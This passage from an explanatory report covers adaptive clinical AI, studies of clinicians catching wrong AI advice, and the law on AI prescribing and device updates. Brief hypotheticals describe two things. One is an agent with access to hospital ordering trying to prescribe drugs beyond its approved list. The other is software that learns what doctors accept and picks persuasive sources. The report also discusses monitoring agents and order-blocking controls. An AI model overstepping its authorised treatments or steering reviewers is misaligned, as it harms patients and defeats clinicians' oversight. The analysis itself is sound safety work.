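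Every Sunday, the algorithm updated its estimates with data from all participants. Unlike an insulin pump, it therefore changed the rules for everyone. It used a form of Thompson sampling, but the researchers set limits on the resulting probabilities. If x is the estimated benefit of a prompt, then the chance of sending it is the average, over the algorithm's uncertainty about x, of

Lmin + (Lmax − Lmin) / [1 + c × exp(−bx)]ᵏ,

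where Lmin and Lmax are the lowest and highest permitted probabilities and b, c and k determine the shape of the curve between them. With limits of 0.2 and 0.8, for example, the algorithm would still send a prompt 20% of the time when it was practically certain that prompts didn't help. Over a participant's 140 decisions, the expected number of prompts would lie between 28 and 112. These limits ensure that researchers have enough decisions of both kinds to compare after the trial.

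A lower limit forces the software to explore. This does little harm when the option is a reminder, but with a drug, a 20% minimum would mean giving one patient in five a treatment the software rated as worse. The limits would also have to apply only to treatments already approved for the patient, since a 20% minimum for drug D would guarantee breaches. Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024) similarly note in *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* that when an action may have side effects, such as giving a drug, the patient's current condition restricts which actions are available.

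Staff checked the number of prompts on a dashboard every day and contacted the software team if anyone received too many or too few. The software sorted faults by severity. Red faults threatened participants or the trial data, yellow faults interfered with learning, and green faults had to be recorded so analysts could allow for them. A yellow alert showed that requests for app data had exceeded a limit as more people joined and had come back empty.

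The team had planned for such failures. Each morning, the system prepared a schedule for the next 70 days, so a phone could follow its last schedule if the service went down. This happened to 23 participants in November 2023 and 24 in January 2024. If the software couldn't build a new schedule, it sent each prompt with a probability of 50%. Random choice is a reasonable fallback for reminders, but a system that manages blood pressure should keep the patient on the current approved dose or call a clinician.

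By the end, the algorithm seemed to have learned that prompts helped in certain situations. Trella and colleagues tested this by simulating the trial 500 times with prompts set to have no effect in the situation being tested. For people who had brushed poorly, received few prompts and not opened the app the day before, the evidence that evening prompts worked was stronger than the simulations produced by chance. For a similar group in the morning, who had received more prompts, the algorithm's estimate also rose, but the simulations often showed the same rise. A committee could ask for such a test before accepting a claim about D based on an adaptive system's results, although the test would not remove confounding.

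### How platform trials add a drug

Trella and colleagues distinguish their algorithm, which was part of the treatment, from algorithms that are part of a trial's design. An algorithm of the second kind can move patients between drugs, but doctors no longer need it once the trial has produced a result.

REMAP-CAP, an international trial for people with severe pneumonia, uses response-adaptive randomisation, in which a treatment's share of new patients rises as evidence in its favour accumulates. Each hospital chooses which of the protocol's treatments to offer, and patients cannot receive an option that would be unsafe for them. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the investigators added tocilizumab and sarilumab, two arthritis drugs that dampen inflammation. They first had to write the drugs into the protocol and obtain ethics and regulatory approval. In 2021, they reported that 27% of patients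 who received either drug died in hospital, compared with 36% of the control group.

I-SPY 2, a trial of drugs given before surgery for breast cancer, adapts separately for different types of tumour. A drug leaves the trial as a success when its predicted chance of succeeding in a 300-patient confirmatory trial reaches 85% for at least one tumour type. New drugs enter through protocol amendments, so the trial doesn't have to restart each time.

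Suppose the blood-pressure clinics run a trial with A and B. Of the first 50 patients on each drug, 30 reach control on A and 25 on B. With a uniform prior for both drugs, the probability that A is better is about 84%. If the algorithm used this probability directly, A would get 84 of the next 100 patients. Trial designers often make the shift more gradual, for instance by taking square roots:

A's share = √0.84 / (√0.84 + √0.16) ≈ 0.70.

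Meanwhile, doctors elsewhere in the clinics report good results with D. No trial patients receive it because it isn't in the protocol. The investigators then propose an amendment to add it, the ethics committee and regulator approve the amendment, and a third of new patients receive D until the next analysis.

| Next 100 patients | A | B | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 50 | 50 | 0 |
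| After the first analysis | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| After approval of the amendment | 47 | 20 | 33 |

The algorithm made the change between the first two rows by itself, under a rule the investigators had written beforehand, but people decided to add D.

Adaptive randomisation benefits the trial's own patients less than it might seem. If A controls the disease in 60% of patients and B in 50%, giving A to 70 of 100 patients produces 57 successes, compared with 55 under equal allocation, but evidence about B accumulates more slowly. Timing can also bias the results. If D is added later, when new patients are less ill, it will look better than A, so analysts should compare patients given D with those randomised to A during the same period, or adjust for the date.

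### Choice among many drugs

No trial described here let software choose freely among many drugs or devices. Vaknin-Dembinsky, Hurvitz and colleagues ran an unusual trial in multiple sclerosis, reported in *A novel therapeutic regimen based on the constrained-disorder principles*, but their algorithm only varied the regimen of one drug, dimethyl fumarate. They say their findings are not enough to establish that this works.

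Insulin is also an unusually favourable case for automation. A sensor provides 288 readings a day, so the controller can detect and correct many errors within hours, whereas the blood-pressure system receives its reward only every two months. Insulin doses also lie on a scale, so a patient's response to 10 units is a useful guide to the response to 11. A patient's response to one blood-pressure drug is a much poorer guide to the response to another, which may act differently and have different side effects.

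The number of patients needed grows quickly with the number of treatment options. Detecting a 15-point difference takes about 150 patients per drug, so a trial of 20 drugs would need 3,000 patients of one kind. Testing every pair of those drugs as well would add 190 combinations and 28,500 patients, even without correcting for the many comparisons. An adaptive trial could drop poor options early and need fewer patients, but there would still be little evidence on rare combinations. For devices, the result may also depend on how well staff and patients use them.

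Zhao notes that studies of mobile health tools often include randomisation but tend to measure short-term behaviour, such as responding to a message, instead of lasting health. They can also randomise rapidly in ways that would be unethical with a high-risk treatment. Zhao therefore wants researchers to match their claims to the authority the software had in the study. Under that rule, the insulin trials support automatic insulin dosing within set limits, and Oralytics supports learning when to send a reminder.

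These trials also provide almost no evidence about whether an adaptive system would keep to an approved list of treatments if it were able to go beyond it. A pump filled with insulin cannot start another drug, and a program that can only send or withhold reminders cannot prescribe. An agent with access to a hospital's ordering system could attempt to do both, and a trial of such an agent would have to count the orders its controls blocked as well as those that reached patients.

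## Studies of whether clinicians catch wrong recommendations

In the hospital insulin trials, physicians adopted 90% of one system's recommendations and 99% of the other's. Rates this high could mean that the advice was good or that the physicians hardly checked it. Researchers can distinguish the two by giving clinicians some deliberately wrong advice. Psychologists call the tendency to follow automated advice despite contrary information automation bias. If clinicians have this tendency, requiring a doctor's agreement before the blood-pressure system switches a drug limits the system less than the committee expects.

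### Wrong advice on doses and treatments

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, tested whether physicians catch wrong recommendations in a simulated ward with a mannequin, working monitors and a researcher playing the nurse. Each of 38 intensive care physicians saw six patients with sepsis and chose doses of fluid and vasopressor before and after seeing a recommendation. The physicians believed an AI had produced the recommendations, but the researchers had written them, and two of the six were dangerously high or low. The physicians then said whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically.

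Physicians would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations (95% confidence interval 75 to 91%) and 29% of the safe ones. The study's summary gives 92% for unsafe recommendations, but that figure includes physicians who only asked for a senior opinion. At 83%, about 13 of the 76 unsafe doses would have gone ahead. Physicians disagree about the right doses in sepsis, so some refusals of safe recommendations may have been reasonable.

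The conditions probably made errors easier to catch. The unsafe doses were extreme, nobody was in a hurry, and the physicians knew that the AI had not been tested prospectively. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested time pressure in pathology and reports that specialists abandoned a correct estimate for a wrong one from the AI in 38 of 560 assessments (7%). This happened about as often with time pressure as without it, but the errors seemed larger under pressure.

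Explanations did not help much in intensive care. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) reports an earlier computer-based experiment with 86 doctors. The AI Clinician's suggestions shifted their fluid doses by an average of 90 mL an hour, or 85 mL an hour when an explanation was added. How useful doctors found the explanations was unrelated to how far they followed the advice. In the simulated ward, eye-tracking of 19 physicians showed that they looked more at the AI's screen when its advice was unsafe, but did not look more at its explanations or the patient's chart.

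Doctors might still recognise bad advice later from their patients' results. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, using an invented disease and drug. An AI had supposedly labelled 30 patients as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as less sensitive, but the labels meant nothing. For each patient, the doctor decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

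| | Experiment 1: drug works | Experiment 2: drug is useless |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physicians | 105 | 118 |
| Recovery with and without the drug | 70% and 20% | 70% and 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients who received it | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients who received it | 56% | 37% |
| Physicians' ratings of its effect (out of 100) | 70 and 51 | 68 and 47 |
| Correct rating | 50 | 0 |

The labels had a large effect on treatment, more than 0.9 standard deviations in both experiments. In the first, the difference would mean about 17 fewer recoveries per 100 patients labelled "less sensitive". In the second, physicians gave a useless drug mainly to the patients the AI had recommended it for, saw most of them recover and concluded that the drug worked.

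This could happen with drug D if doctors gave it to patients for whom the system ranks it first. But the physicians had no other knowledge of the disease, and nobody told them how reliable the AI was. Vinas and colleagues accept that following the AI may have been sensible under those conditions, although the physicians' ratings of the drug should still have reflected the recoveries.

### What agreement rates conceal

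In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), 59 nurses and 9 physicians read short cases, each with an AI diagnosis and recommendation. They accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations, despite receiving feedback after every case, and rejected 16% of the correct ones. Their reported trust was about 0.4 standard deviations lower for the wrong recommendations. The sample was small, recruited online and made up mostly of nurses, so the figures may not apply to doctors who prescribe.

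Suppose 50 of 1,000 recommendations in the blood-pressure clinics are wrong. The table applies the rates from the two experiments and adds a reviewer who accepts every recommendation.

| Reviewer | Wrong recommendations accepted | Correct recommendations refused | Agreement rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepts everything | 50 | 0 | 100% |
| Rates from Choudhury and colleagues | 25 | About 156 | 82% |
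| Rates from Festor and colleagues | About 9 | About 275 | 68% |

A reviewer who accepts every recommendation has the highest possible agreement rate but catches no errors. A high rate is therefore reassuring only if someone has separately checked how often the advice is right and how often reviewers notice when it is wrong. The same applies to agreement rates in Utah's pilots of AI prescribing.

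Clinicians may catch fewer errors in practice than the table suggests, because a third of the advice in the simulated ward and half in the written cases was wrong. People can become less careful when an AI has usually been right. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that began with ten correct suggestions to establish the AI's credibility. When later suggestions were wrong, very experienced radiologists rated 45.5% of the images correctly, compared with 82.3% when the suggestions were right.

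None of these experiments asked clinicians to check whether a treatment was authorised. Many doctors would consider D a sensible choice, so they might approve it as readily as any safe recommendation, whereas a mask doesn't depend on anyone noticing that D is unauthorised.

### When advice helps and when it misleads

Clinicians can also make errors by rejecting correct recommendations. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, a study of ear images, clinicians rejected the AI's diagnosis in 104 cases where it differed from their own, and their final diagnosis was right in only 32% of those cases. Across 1,300 assessments, AI support corrected 384 errors and introduced 46. Teaching clinicians to reject recommendations more often could therefore harm patients if the AI is usually right.

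Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, found a similar balance for dermatology questions, many of them on diagnosis and treatment. The 46 physicians first answered alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 cases the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. Physicians abandoned their correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought at least one source supported the AI's answer, and in 2 of the 25 where they saw no such support.

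The researchers didn't assign good or bad sources at random, so the sources may not have caused the whole difference. A physician who already finds an answer plausible may be more likely to judge that a source supports it. Still, a reference under a recommendation to start D could make the recommendation more persuasive without making it correct or authorised.

Some apparent automation bias is ordinary error. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors who saw the AI's suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis in 57% of the consultations where it was wrong. Doctors who couldn't see the suggestion made the same mistake in 40%. The difference was not statistically significant, and treating the 57% alone as a measure of the AI's influence would greatly exaggerate it.

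*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real care, found no detectable change in physicians' notes or treatment plans when they had a chatbot's assessment. This is some evidence against wholesale copying, although the trial doesn't show what the physicians would have done with dangerous advice.

### Prescribing alerts in everyday use

Hospitals have long used software that warns doctors about their orders. Doctors can override a warning and go ahead with the order anyway. According to the review *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, they override between 49% and 96% of drug interaction warnings, depending on the hospital, with a median of 87%.

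Many of these overrides are probably justified. At one academic medical centre in the review, doctors received an average of 48 alerts per admission, and reviewers later judged 92% of them clinically insignificant. That leaves about four per admission that mattered, but the 92% figure doesn't show how many of those four the doctors dismissed. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that false alarms can make overriding a habit, which leads doctors to miss true alarms.

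Override rates also depend on the patient. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers alerts for patients whose genes affect how they process certain painkillers. Doctors overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts, or 37%. The rate was 60% for patients who had taken such a painkiller before and, calculated from the same counts, only about 4% for the others. Doctors may have reasoned that the patient had tolerated the drug or renewed a familiar prescription without much thought, and the counts are consistent with both explanations.

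Alerts that are harder to dismiss stop a much higher share of prescriptions. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports results from a hospital with three levels of alert. Mandatory alerts stopped 97% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings 54% and reminders 1%. The hospital reserved mandatory alerts for more serious problems, so the difference isn't due to the alert level alone. Prescriptions for an inappropriate purpose often went through because the hospital had downgraded those alerts to reminders. In the blood-pressure clinics, a reminder that C is not approved for swollen ankles might be about as ineffective.

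### The dispute over the clinician in the loop

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, *BMJ*, 2026) argues that clinicians' review cannot serve as a failsafe and that relying on it shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. The FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend such review. In the article's example, an endocrinologist judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the tool's output could lead to an unnecessary biopsy, while overriding it requires extra documentation and may leave the doctor liable if the tool was right.

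One argument against relying on clinician review is that it expects doctors who already work at the limits of their time and attention to detect the errors of complex systems as well. The experiments partly support this argument. Clinicians catch many errors, especially extreme ones, so review has some value, but none of the experiments found a catch rate near 100%.

In *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (2025), Jia, Evans and colleagues, some of them at the University of York, also doubt that a human should review everything, but they propose giving the AI more autonomy. They argue that using AI only for support takes up scarce clinical time, can bias clinicians towards a wrong answer and fails to take advantage of the fact that humans and AI make different errors. They would let the AI decide some cases alone, leave others to clinicians and have both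 work on the rest. The choice would depend on the task, the patient's context, the stakes, the AI's confidence and the known weaknesses of the AI and of clinicians.

Their worked example is reading bowel biopsies, 30% to 40% of which are normal. They consider intensive care less suitable because patients vary more and treatment needs constant adjustment. Managing blood pressure is slower, but it also depends on context that a system may lack, such as a patient's recent falls. The argument therefore supports letting a system adjust doses on its own within agreed ranges more strongly than letting it change drugs on its own.

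One proposed remedy for automation bias is to have clinicians decide before they see the AI's advice. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research in which this reduced over-reliance. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial of diagnosis in which the AI gave either the first or the second opinion. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that both arrangements improved on conventional resources, so doctors who decide first can still benefit from the advice. But the physicians in the simulated ward and the dermatology study also decided first and still accepted some wrong advice.

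Clinics can also ask doctors to review fewer proposals. A doctor with 100 minutes for 100 proposals has one minute for each. If 80 of them are dose changes that the doctor approved at enrolment, and these skip review, the other 20 can get five minutes each. This works only if the 80 are low-risk, so someone still needs to check a sample of them. Jia and colleagues add that any update to the AI should prompt a review of which cases it may decide alone.

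Alert quality also matters. The medical centre withdrew its system after finding that 92% of the alerts were insignificant, then redesigned it to produce 75% fewer alerts. Some alerts go to the wrong person or appear at the wrong time. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes how an alert about unverified medication lists appeared when physicians opened the process before pharmacists had finished their part.

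### Learning from refusals

A doctor's refusal can also change what the system recommends to other patients, if the software retrains on overrides as *Learning from Disagreement* proposes. If the software recommends treatment r and the doctor orders a′ instead, the software records that the doctor preferred a′ for this patient. It then adjusts its reward model, R, so that a′ scores higher relative to r. The model assumes that

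P(doctor prefers a′ to r) = σ(β(κ) × [R(a′) − R(r)]), with β(κ) = β₀ + β₁κ.

Here σ converts any number into a probability, and κ is the doctor's estimated skill in that area, from 0 to 1. The constants β₀ and β₁ determine how much skill affects the weight of a response. R also depends on the patient's condition and the clinic's payment contract. Changing a dose from 10 mg to 5 mg provides more information than just refusing it, because the change also shows the direction of the error.

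The proposal's main claim is that such data can bring recommendations closer to expert judgement, because doctors often know things that aren't in the record. But doctors also refuse recommendations for other reasons, so the software tries to classify each refusal by whether the doctor has private information about the patient, disagrees clinically, lacks time, is following a clinic protocol or lacks the skill to carry out the treatment. Only clinical disagreement directly changes the reward model at full weight.

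Skill matters because inexperienced doctors may refuse a good treatment they don't feel able to manage. Suppose 35 of 50 doctors refuse a treatment and have a skill score κ of 0.2, while the 15 who accept it have a κ of 0.9. If every response counts equally, the software learns that the treatment is poor. If each response instead has a weight of β₀ + β₁κ, with β₀ = 0.1 and β₁ = 1, the refusals total 10.5 and the acceptances 15, so the software keeps the treatment. Raising β₀ to 0.5 changes the totals to 24.5 and 21, and the software drops it. The correction therefore depends on choosing β₀ and β₁ well.

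The software estimates κ partly from how well its own reward model predicts a doctor's choices. A doctor who often disagrees with it may therefore seem less skilled and have less influence. *Learning from Disagreement* acknowledges this circularity and proposes rejecting any model whose preferred treatments are associated with worse patient outcomes after adjustment for confounding. It also warns that doctors who accept nearly everything provide almost no information, and that once the software stops recommending a treatment, no new responses can show that stopping was a mistake. The framework came from work on a single platform, and its developers have not yet reported validation results.

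This design could also lead the software to learn what doctors accept instead of what helps patients, although nobody has demonstrated this in such a system. Suppose doctors accept 95% of proposals to raise A by one step and 60% of proposals to switch to B. Of those treated, the dose increase brings 10 in 100 patients under control and the switch 20 in 100. Even allowing for refusals, proposing the switch helps more patients, about 12 in 100 compared with 9.5. But a system that learned only from acceptance would favour the dose increase. If it could also choose which sources to display, it might learn to select the most persuasive ones.

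In the proposal, ordering something completely different from the recommendation suggests either that a protocol rules the recommendation out or that the doctor lacks skill. If the system recommended D and a doctor refused because the committee hadn't approved it, the software could misclassify the refusal as a lack of skill. It would then give the refusal less weight and might offer the doctor extra help with starting D. The clinics can avoid this by keeping D off the system's menu and letting doctors record "not authorised" as a reason for refusing, which the software would never treat as evidence about a drug's benefit.

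## What the law lets a clinical AI prescribe and change

The clinics can decide on their own to keep drug D off the system's menu, but adding it isn't entirely up to them. Prescribing law determines whose orders a pharmacy may fill, and device law determines which software changes need a regulator's permission. US federal law doesn't currently recognise software as a prescriber, and the maker of the blood-pressure system would almost certainly need a new FDA application before the system could start patients on D.

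### Who counts as a prescriber

The federal drug statute, published on govinfo, requires a licensed practitioner for prescription drugs, and each state decides who counts as one. Physicians can prescribe in every state, while the powers of nurse practitioners, physician assistants and pharmacists vary. Software may prepare an order or send it to the pharmacy, but a licensed person has to issue it.

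Controlled drugs, such as some sleeping pills, have additional rules. For the less tightly controlled classes, the federal regulation published on FindLaw requires a practitioner's signed prescription, an electronic one that meets federal standards, or an oral one that the pharmacist writes down. A state can relax its own rules but can't waive federal law. Utah has relaxed its rules with waivers that drew a federal objection.

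Representative David Schweikert introduced the Healthy Technology Act of 2025 (H.R. 238) on 7 January 2025. The bill text, U.S. Congress' *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (2025), would expand the federal definition of a "practitioner licensed by law to administer such drug" to include AI that meets two conditions. According to the summary in LegiPlex's *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (2025), state law must authorise the AI to prescribe "the drug involved", and the FDA must have approved, cleared or authorised the AI. PolicySoup's bill tracker, *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (2025), lists emergency use authorisation among the FDA routes that would count.

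Under the first condition, a state's permission for an AI to prescribe A, B and C would not extend to D. The new definition would apply only to the subsection on prescriptions, so it probably wouldn't change the separate rules on controlled drugs. The bill was still with the House Committee on Energy and Commerce in late July 2026, according to PolicySoup. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in January 2027.

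### When software is a medical device

Software that only advises doctors may also need FDA authorisation. Congress exempted some decision support from device law in 2016, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. The current edition dates from 29 January 2026, and Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces its text. To be exempt, software must meet all four of these criteria:

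- It does not analyse medical images, or signals or patterns from diagnostic tests and sensors.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decision or gives the professional recommendations.
- It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the software.

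The blood-pressure system fails the third criterion because it changes doses itself. The FDA applies the exemption only to software that does not replace or direct a health professional's judgement, and it defines a health professional as someone who is licensed, registered or certified. Software that advises patients directly is also a device, and one of the FDA's examples is a program that calculates mealtime insulin doses for a person with diabetes.

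A version that only advised doctors would be harder to classify. The FDA treats a single blood-pressure result as medical information, but repeated measurements can form a "pattern", which would fail the first criterion for the exemption. In one example, software predicts hospital admission for heart failure from daily readings such as heart rate and blood pressure. The FDA calls it a device because its output is too specific and supports urgent decisions. The agency does not object to the daily readings, which suggests that daily home readings might not rule out the exemption.

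A ranked list of A, B and C could meet the third criterion, since the FDA accepts a similar list of arthritis treatments. Recommending just one drug would normally fail it. In January 2026, however, the FDA said it would not enforce device requirements where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA did not explain how developers should decide whether only one option is appropriate. Several drugs are often reasonable for high blood pressure, so the exception probably wouldn't cover much of the system's advice.

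The fourth criterion is the hardest for software that learns to meet. In another FDA example, software that ranks depression treatments using a database of clinical studies counts as a device because doctors can't see the full study reports or tell which studies best match their patient. A ranking that the blood-pressure system learned from the clinics' own records, with only ten patients on D, would probably fail this criterion too. Covington notes that the FDA has not addressed novel data sources in this context, and that the guidance leaves open how the agency will regulate AI-generated prescription renewals.

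The FDA justifies this criterion partly by citing automation bias, which it says gets worse when doctors have to act quickly. But in the experiments on wrong advice, doctors missed some errors even without time pressure.

If an advisory version did qualify for the exemption, its maker could add D to the system's suggestions without applying to the FDA. The main limits would then be the committee's list and the doctors' judgement. The exemption therefore gives makers a reason to keep a doctor formally in charge, even if the doctor accepts nearly every suggestion.

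### How a change plan works

Change plans, which federal law has provided for since December 2022, can spare a maker a new application even for changes that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. The FDA described the contents of a plan in detail in December 2024, and its current guidance, from August 2025, keeps the same three parts:

1. **Description of modifications.** The maker lists a limited number of specific changes that it can test. It explains how often they will happen, whether people or software will make them, and whether they will apply everywhere or only to certain sites or patients.
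2. **Modification protocol.** The maker specifies how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. It also sets the pass mark in advance.
3. **Impact assessment.** The maker weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests and other safeguards will control those risks.

Suppose the maker of the blood-pressure system plans to retrain it every six months. The protocol might require testing each new version on records from clinics that supplied no training data, and a control rate no more than 2 percentage points below the original version's. Under the plan, the maker can release a new version without a new application only if it passes. The maker then records the change and updates the labelling.

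Comparing each update with the original version prevents small losses from adding up. If each version only had to come within 2 points of the previous one, five updates could lower the control rate from 60% to 50% without any of them failing. In an FDA example about a patient monitor, the maker compares the retrained model with the original device.

An update can also raise the average control rate while harming a smaller group. Suppose retraining raises the rate from 60% to 62% for 900 younger patients and lowers it from 60% to 50% for 100 older ones. The overall rate rises to 60.8%, so the update passes. The protocol would need a separate pass mark for older patients to catch the decline. The FDA asks makers how they will detect changes in subgroups and whether they have a plan for returning to an earlier version.

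The FDA will also consider plans for software that updates itself, but it regards these plans as more complex and suggests setting boundaries on the updates. For the blood-pressure system, the mask that limits its orders to A, B and C could be one such boundary.

If a maker departs from its plan, the device generally becomes "adulterated" and "misbranded", and the FDA can seek to seize it or obtain a court order. Most changes to the plan itself need a new submission, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025).

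### Retraining, a higher dose and a fourth drug

Suppose the FDA had authorised the blood-pressure system for the same drugs, doses and patients as the committee's original list.

| Change | Could a change plan cover it? | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retraining on more patients from the same group | Yes | Stated in the FDA's guidance |
| Retraining for patients at one clinic | Yes | FDA example of ventilator software |
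| Treating patients with weak kidneys | Probably not; new application | Inference from the intended-use rule and an FDA example of a new patient group |
| Raising the highest dose of A | Probably not; new application | Inference from an FDA example of a changed drug regimen |
| Adding D | Almost certainly not; new application | Inference from the intended-use rule and FDA examples of new functions |

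A plan covers retraining only if the maker follows the plan's protocol. In the ventilator example, the plan allowed the maker to retrain the software for patients with a particular condition, but the maker then had to test it against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol, so the FDA would require a new application.

The higher dose is less certain. In the closest FDA example, an imaging system is sold together with a drug, and a new version for a modified dosing regimen needs a new application. The comparison is imperfect because A is a separate product and because the FDA's stated reason for requiring the application is that the plan didn't include the new regimen. If the authorisation covered A across the whole dose range on the drug's label, the clinics' lower maximum might be only a local setting, which the committee could raise without changing the device.

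Two examples suggest how the FDA would treat D. In the first, software checks X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes. Its maker uses the same images to train it to find collapsed lungs, which it does equally well. In the second, a patient monitor that could only detect instability once it began turns out, after retraining, to predict it. Each maker would need a new application to offer the new function, however well it worked. The blood-pressure system might likewise learn to use D well from records its maker already had permission to use, but that permission doesn't cover prescribing D.

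A maker might try to avoid this by asking for a broad intended use, such as "managing high blood pressure with approved drugs", and listing D in the plan from the start. The FDA requires planned changes to stay within the intended use, and it considers most changes to a device's indications too hard to assess in advance. The agency would probably want evidence on D before agreeing. If it did agree, the committee could still keep D off the clinics' list.

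### Whether off-label freedom can pass to software

Doctors can use the software off label, just as they can a drug. Federal law lets practitioners use a legally marketed device for any condition within a legitimate relationship with a patient. A doctor could therefore use the blood-pressure system for a pregnant woman, even though the FDA had authorised it only for other patients. The doctor would be responsible for that choice, and the maker still couldn't promote the system for use in pregnancy.

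Doctors can share some of their authority through standing orders, which let nurses or pharmacists give treatments that a doctor has approved in advance. But those nurses and pharmacists have their own licences and can refuse to follow an order. No general rule gives software the same position, so what follows is inference.

Suppose a doctor decides that one patient should take drug A above its labelled dose, and tells the system to give that dose if the patient's average reading stays above 150. The doctor has made the off-label decision and the software only carries it out, although its maker may still need authorisation for that function. If the doctor instead tells the system to choose any drug, nobody with a licence has decided that a particular off-label use suits the patient.

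H.R. 238 would probably not give an AI the full freedom that doctors have in prescribing. To qualify as a practitioner, an AI would need FDA authorisation, which would specify an intended use. If the AI prescribed for a purpose the FDA had not reviewed, it could exceed that authorisation even if the state allowed it to prescribe the drug.

### ADVOCATE and its supervisory agent

ADVOCATE, a programme run by the US federal research funder Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), is trying to get FDA authorisation for an AI that adjusts prescriptions. In its funding call, ARPA-H asked for an agent that "writes and modifies prescriptions" for people who have heart failure or have had a heart attack, and that recommends when a human should step in. The programme page, *ADVOCATE*, lists medications among the things the agent should be able to adjust autonomously.

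By September 2026, ARPA-H had announced the teams and committed up to $33.7 million for the first year of a four-year, $62.7 million programme. Atman Health, Tempus AI and Updoc will develop agents that deal with heart-failure patients between visits. In Updoc's design, a rules system built by clinicians checks every action the conversational AI proposes against approved protocols before the action takes effect. This shield could keep the agent to an approved list if every order has to pass through it.

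Stanford University will build a separate supervisory agent to monitor the treatment agents after deployment. It will first filter for unusual cases, then apply rules, and finally use an auditing agent that researches a case in depth and explains its findings. Each stage uses more computing power than the last. An order for D might not look unusual if many doctors prescribe it, so the rules would need to include the list of authorised drugs. ARPA-H describes the supervisor as detecting unsafe recommendations in real time, which does not guarantee that it can stop an order.

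The supervisor also can't replace a clinician under the decision-support exemption, because the FDA counts only individuals as health professionals. If both agents learned from similar records, they might make the same mistakes. Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory will evaluate the programme independently, which could help reveal them.

Duke University will test the agents across five health systems and rural sites. Kaiser Permanente plans to run them silently alongside normal care and in randomised trials. The companies developing the treatment agents must submit an application to the FDA within 24 months of receiving their contracts, so the deadline probably falls in 2028. In late 2026, the programme had no authorised product.

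Even with FDA authorisation, a clinician would still have to issue the agent's prescriptions or approve its changes in advance, unless prescribing law changes.

### European and UK rules

The EU's 2011 directive on cross-border healthcare defines a prescription as one issued by a member of a regulated health profession who is legally entitled to do so. Authorising software as a medical device does not make it a prescriber in either the EU or the United States.

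The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including AI medical devices that must be assessed by a notified body, an independent organisation that certifies devices. Software that informs treatment decisions usually needs such an assessment under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017. Article 14 of the AI Act requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them while in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, override its output and stop it. The article doesn't require them to approve every decision, so it could allow the blood-pressure system to change doses by itself if staff can monitor and stop it.

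Under Article 15, makers of systems that keep learning after sale must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs become the data for later decisions. In the clinics, this could happen if the system kept choosing treatment A, recorded more successes with A because more patients took it, and then favoured A even more. Article 43 contains something similar to a change plan. If a maker specifies in advance how a learning system may change, and includes this in the original assessment, those changes don't trigger a new assessment under the Act.

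The rules on devices still apply despite that exception. When a notified body has certified a device's design, it must also approve changes that could affect safety, performance or the conditions of use. Devices still on sale under the EU's older directives lose their transitional status if their design or intended purpose changes significantly. Adding D would probably need a new assessment if the certified purpose named only A, B and C, though this is an inference from the general rules.

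The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems don't yet apply. The *National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that an amendment, in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most of these duties would not apply directly.

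In the United Kingdom, the Human Medicines Regulations 2012 list the professionals who may prescribe, and software is not among them. The Medical Devices Regulations 2002 cover software with a medical purpose, such as treatment. The UK has no general AI statute that separately requires human oversight of such systems.

### Who is liable when treatment goes wrong

In US malpractice cases, courts generally ask whether the clinician acted as a reasonably careful clinician in the same field would have. They have decided few cases about clinical AI, so applying this standard to adaptive systems involves some guesswork.

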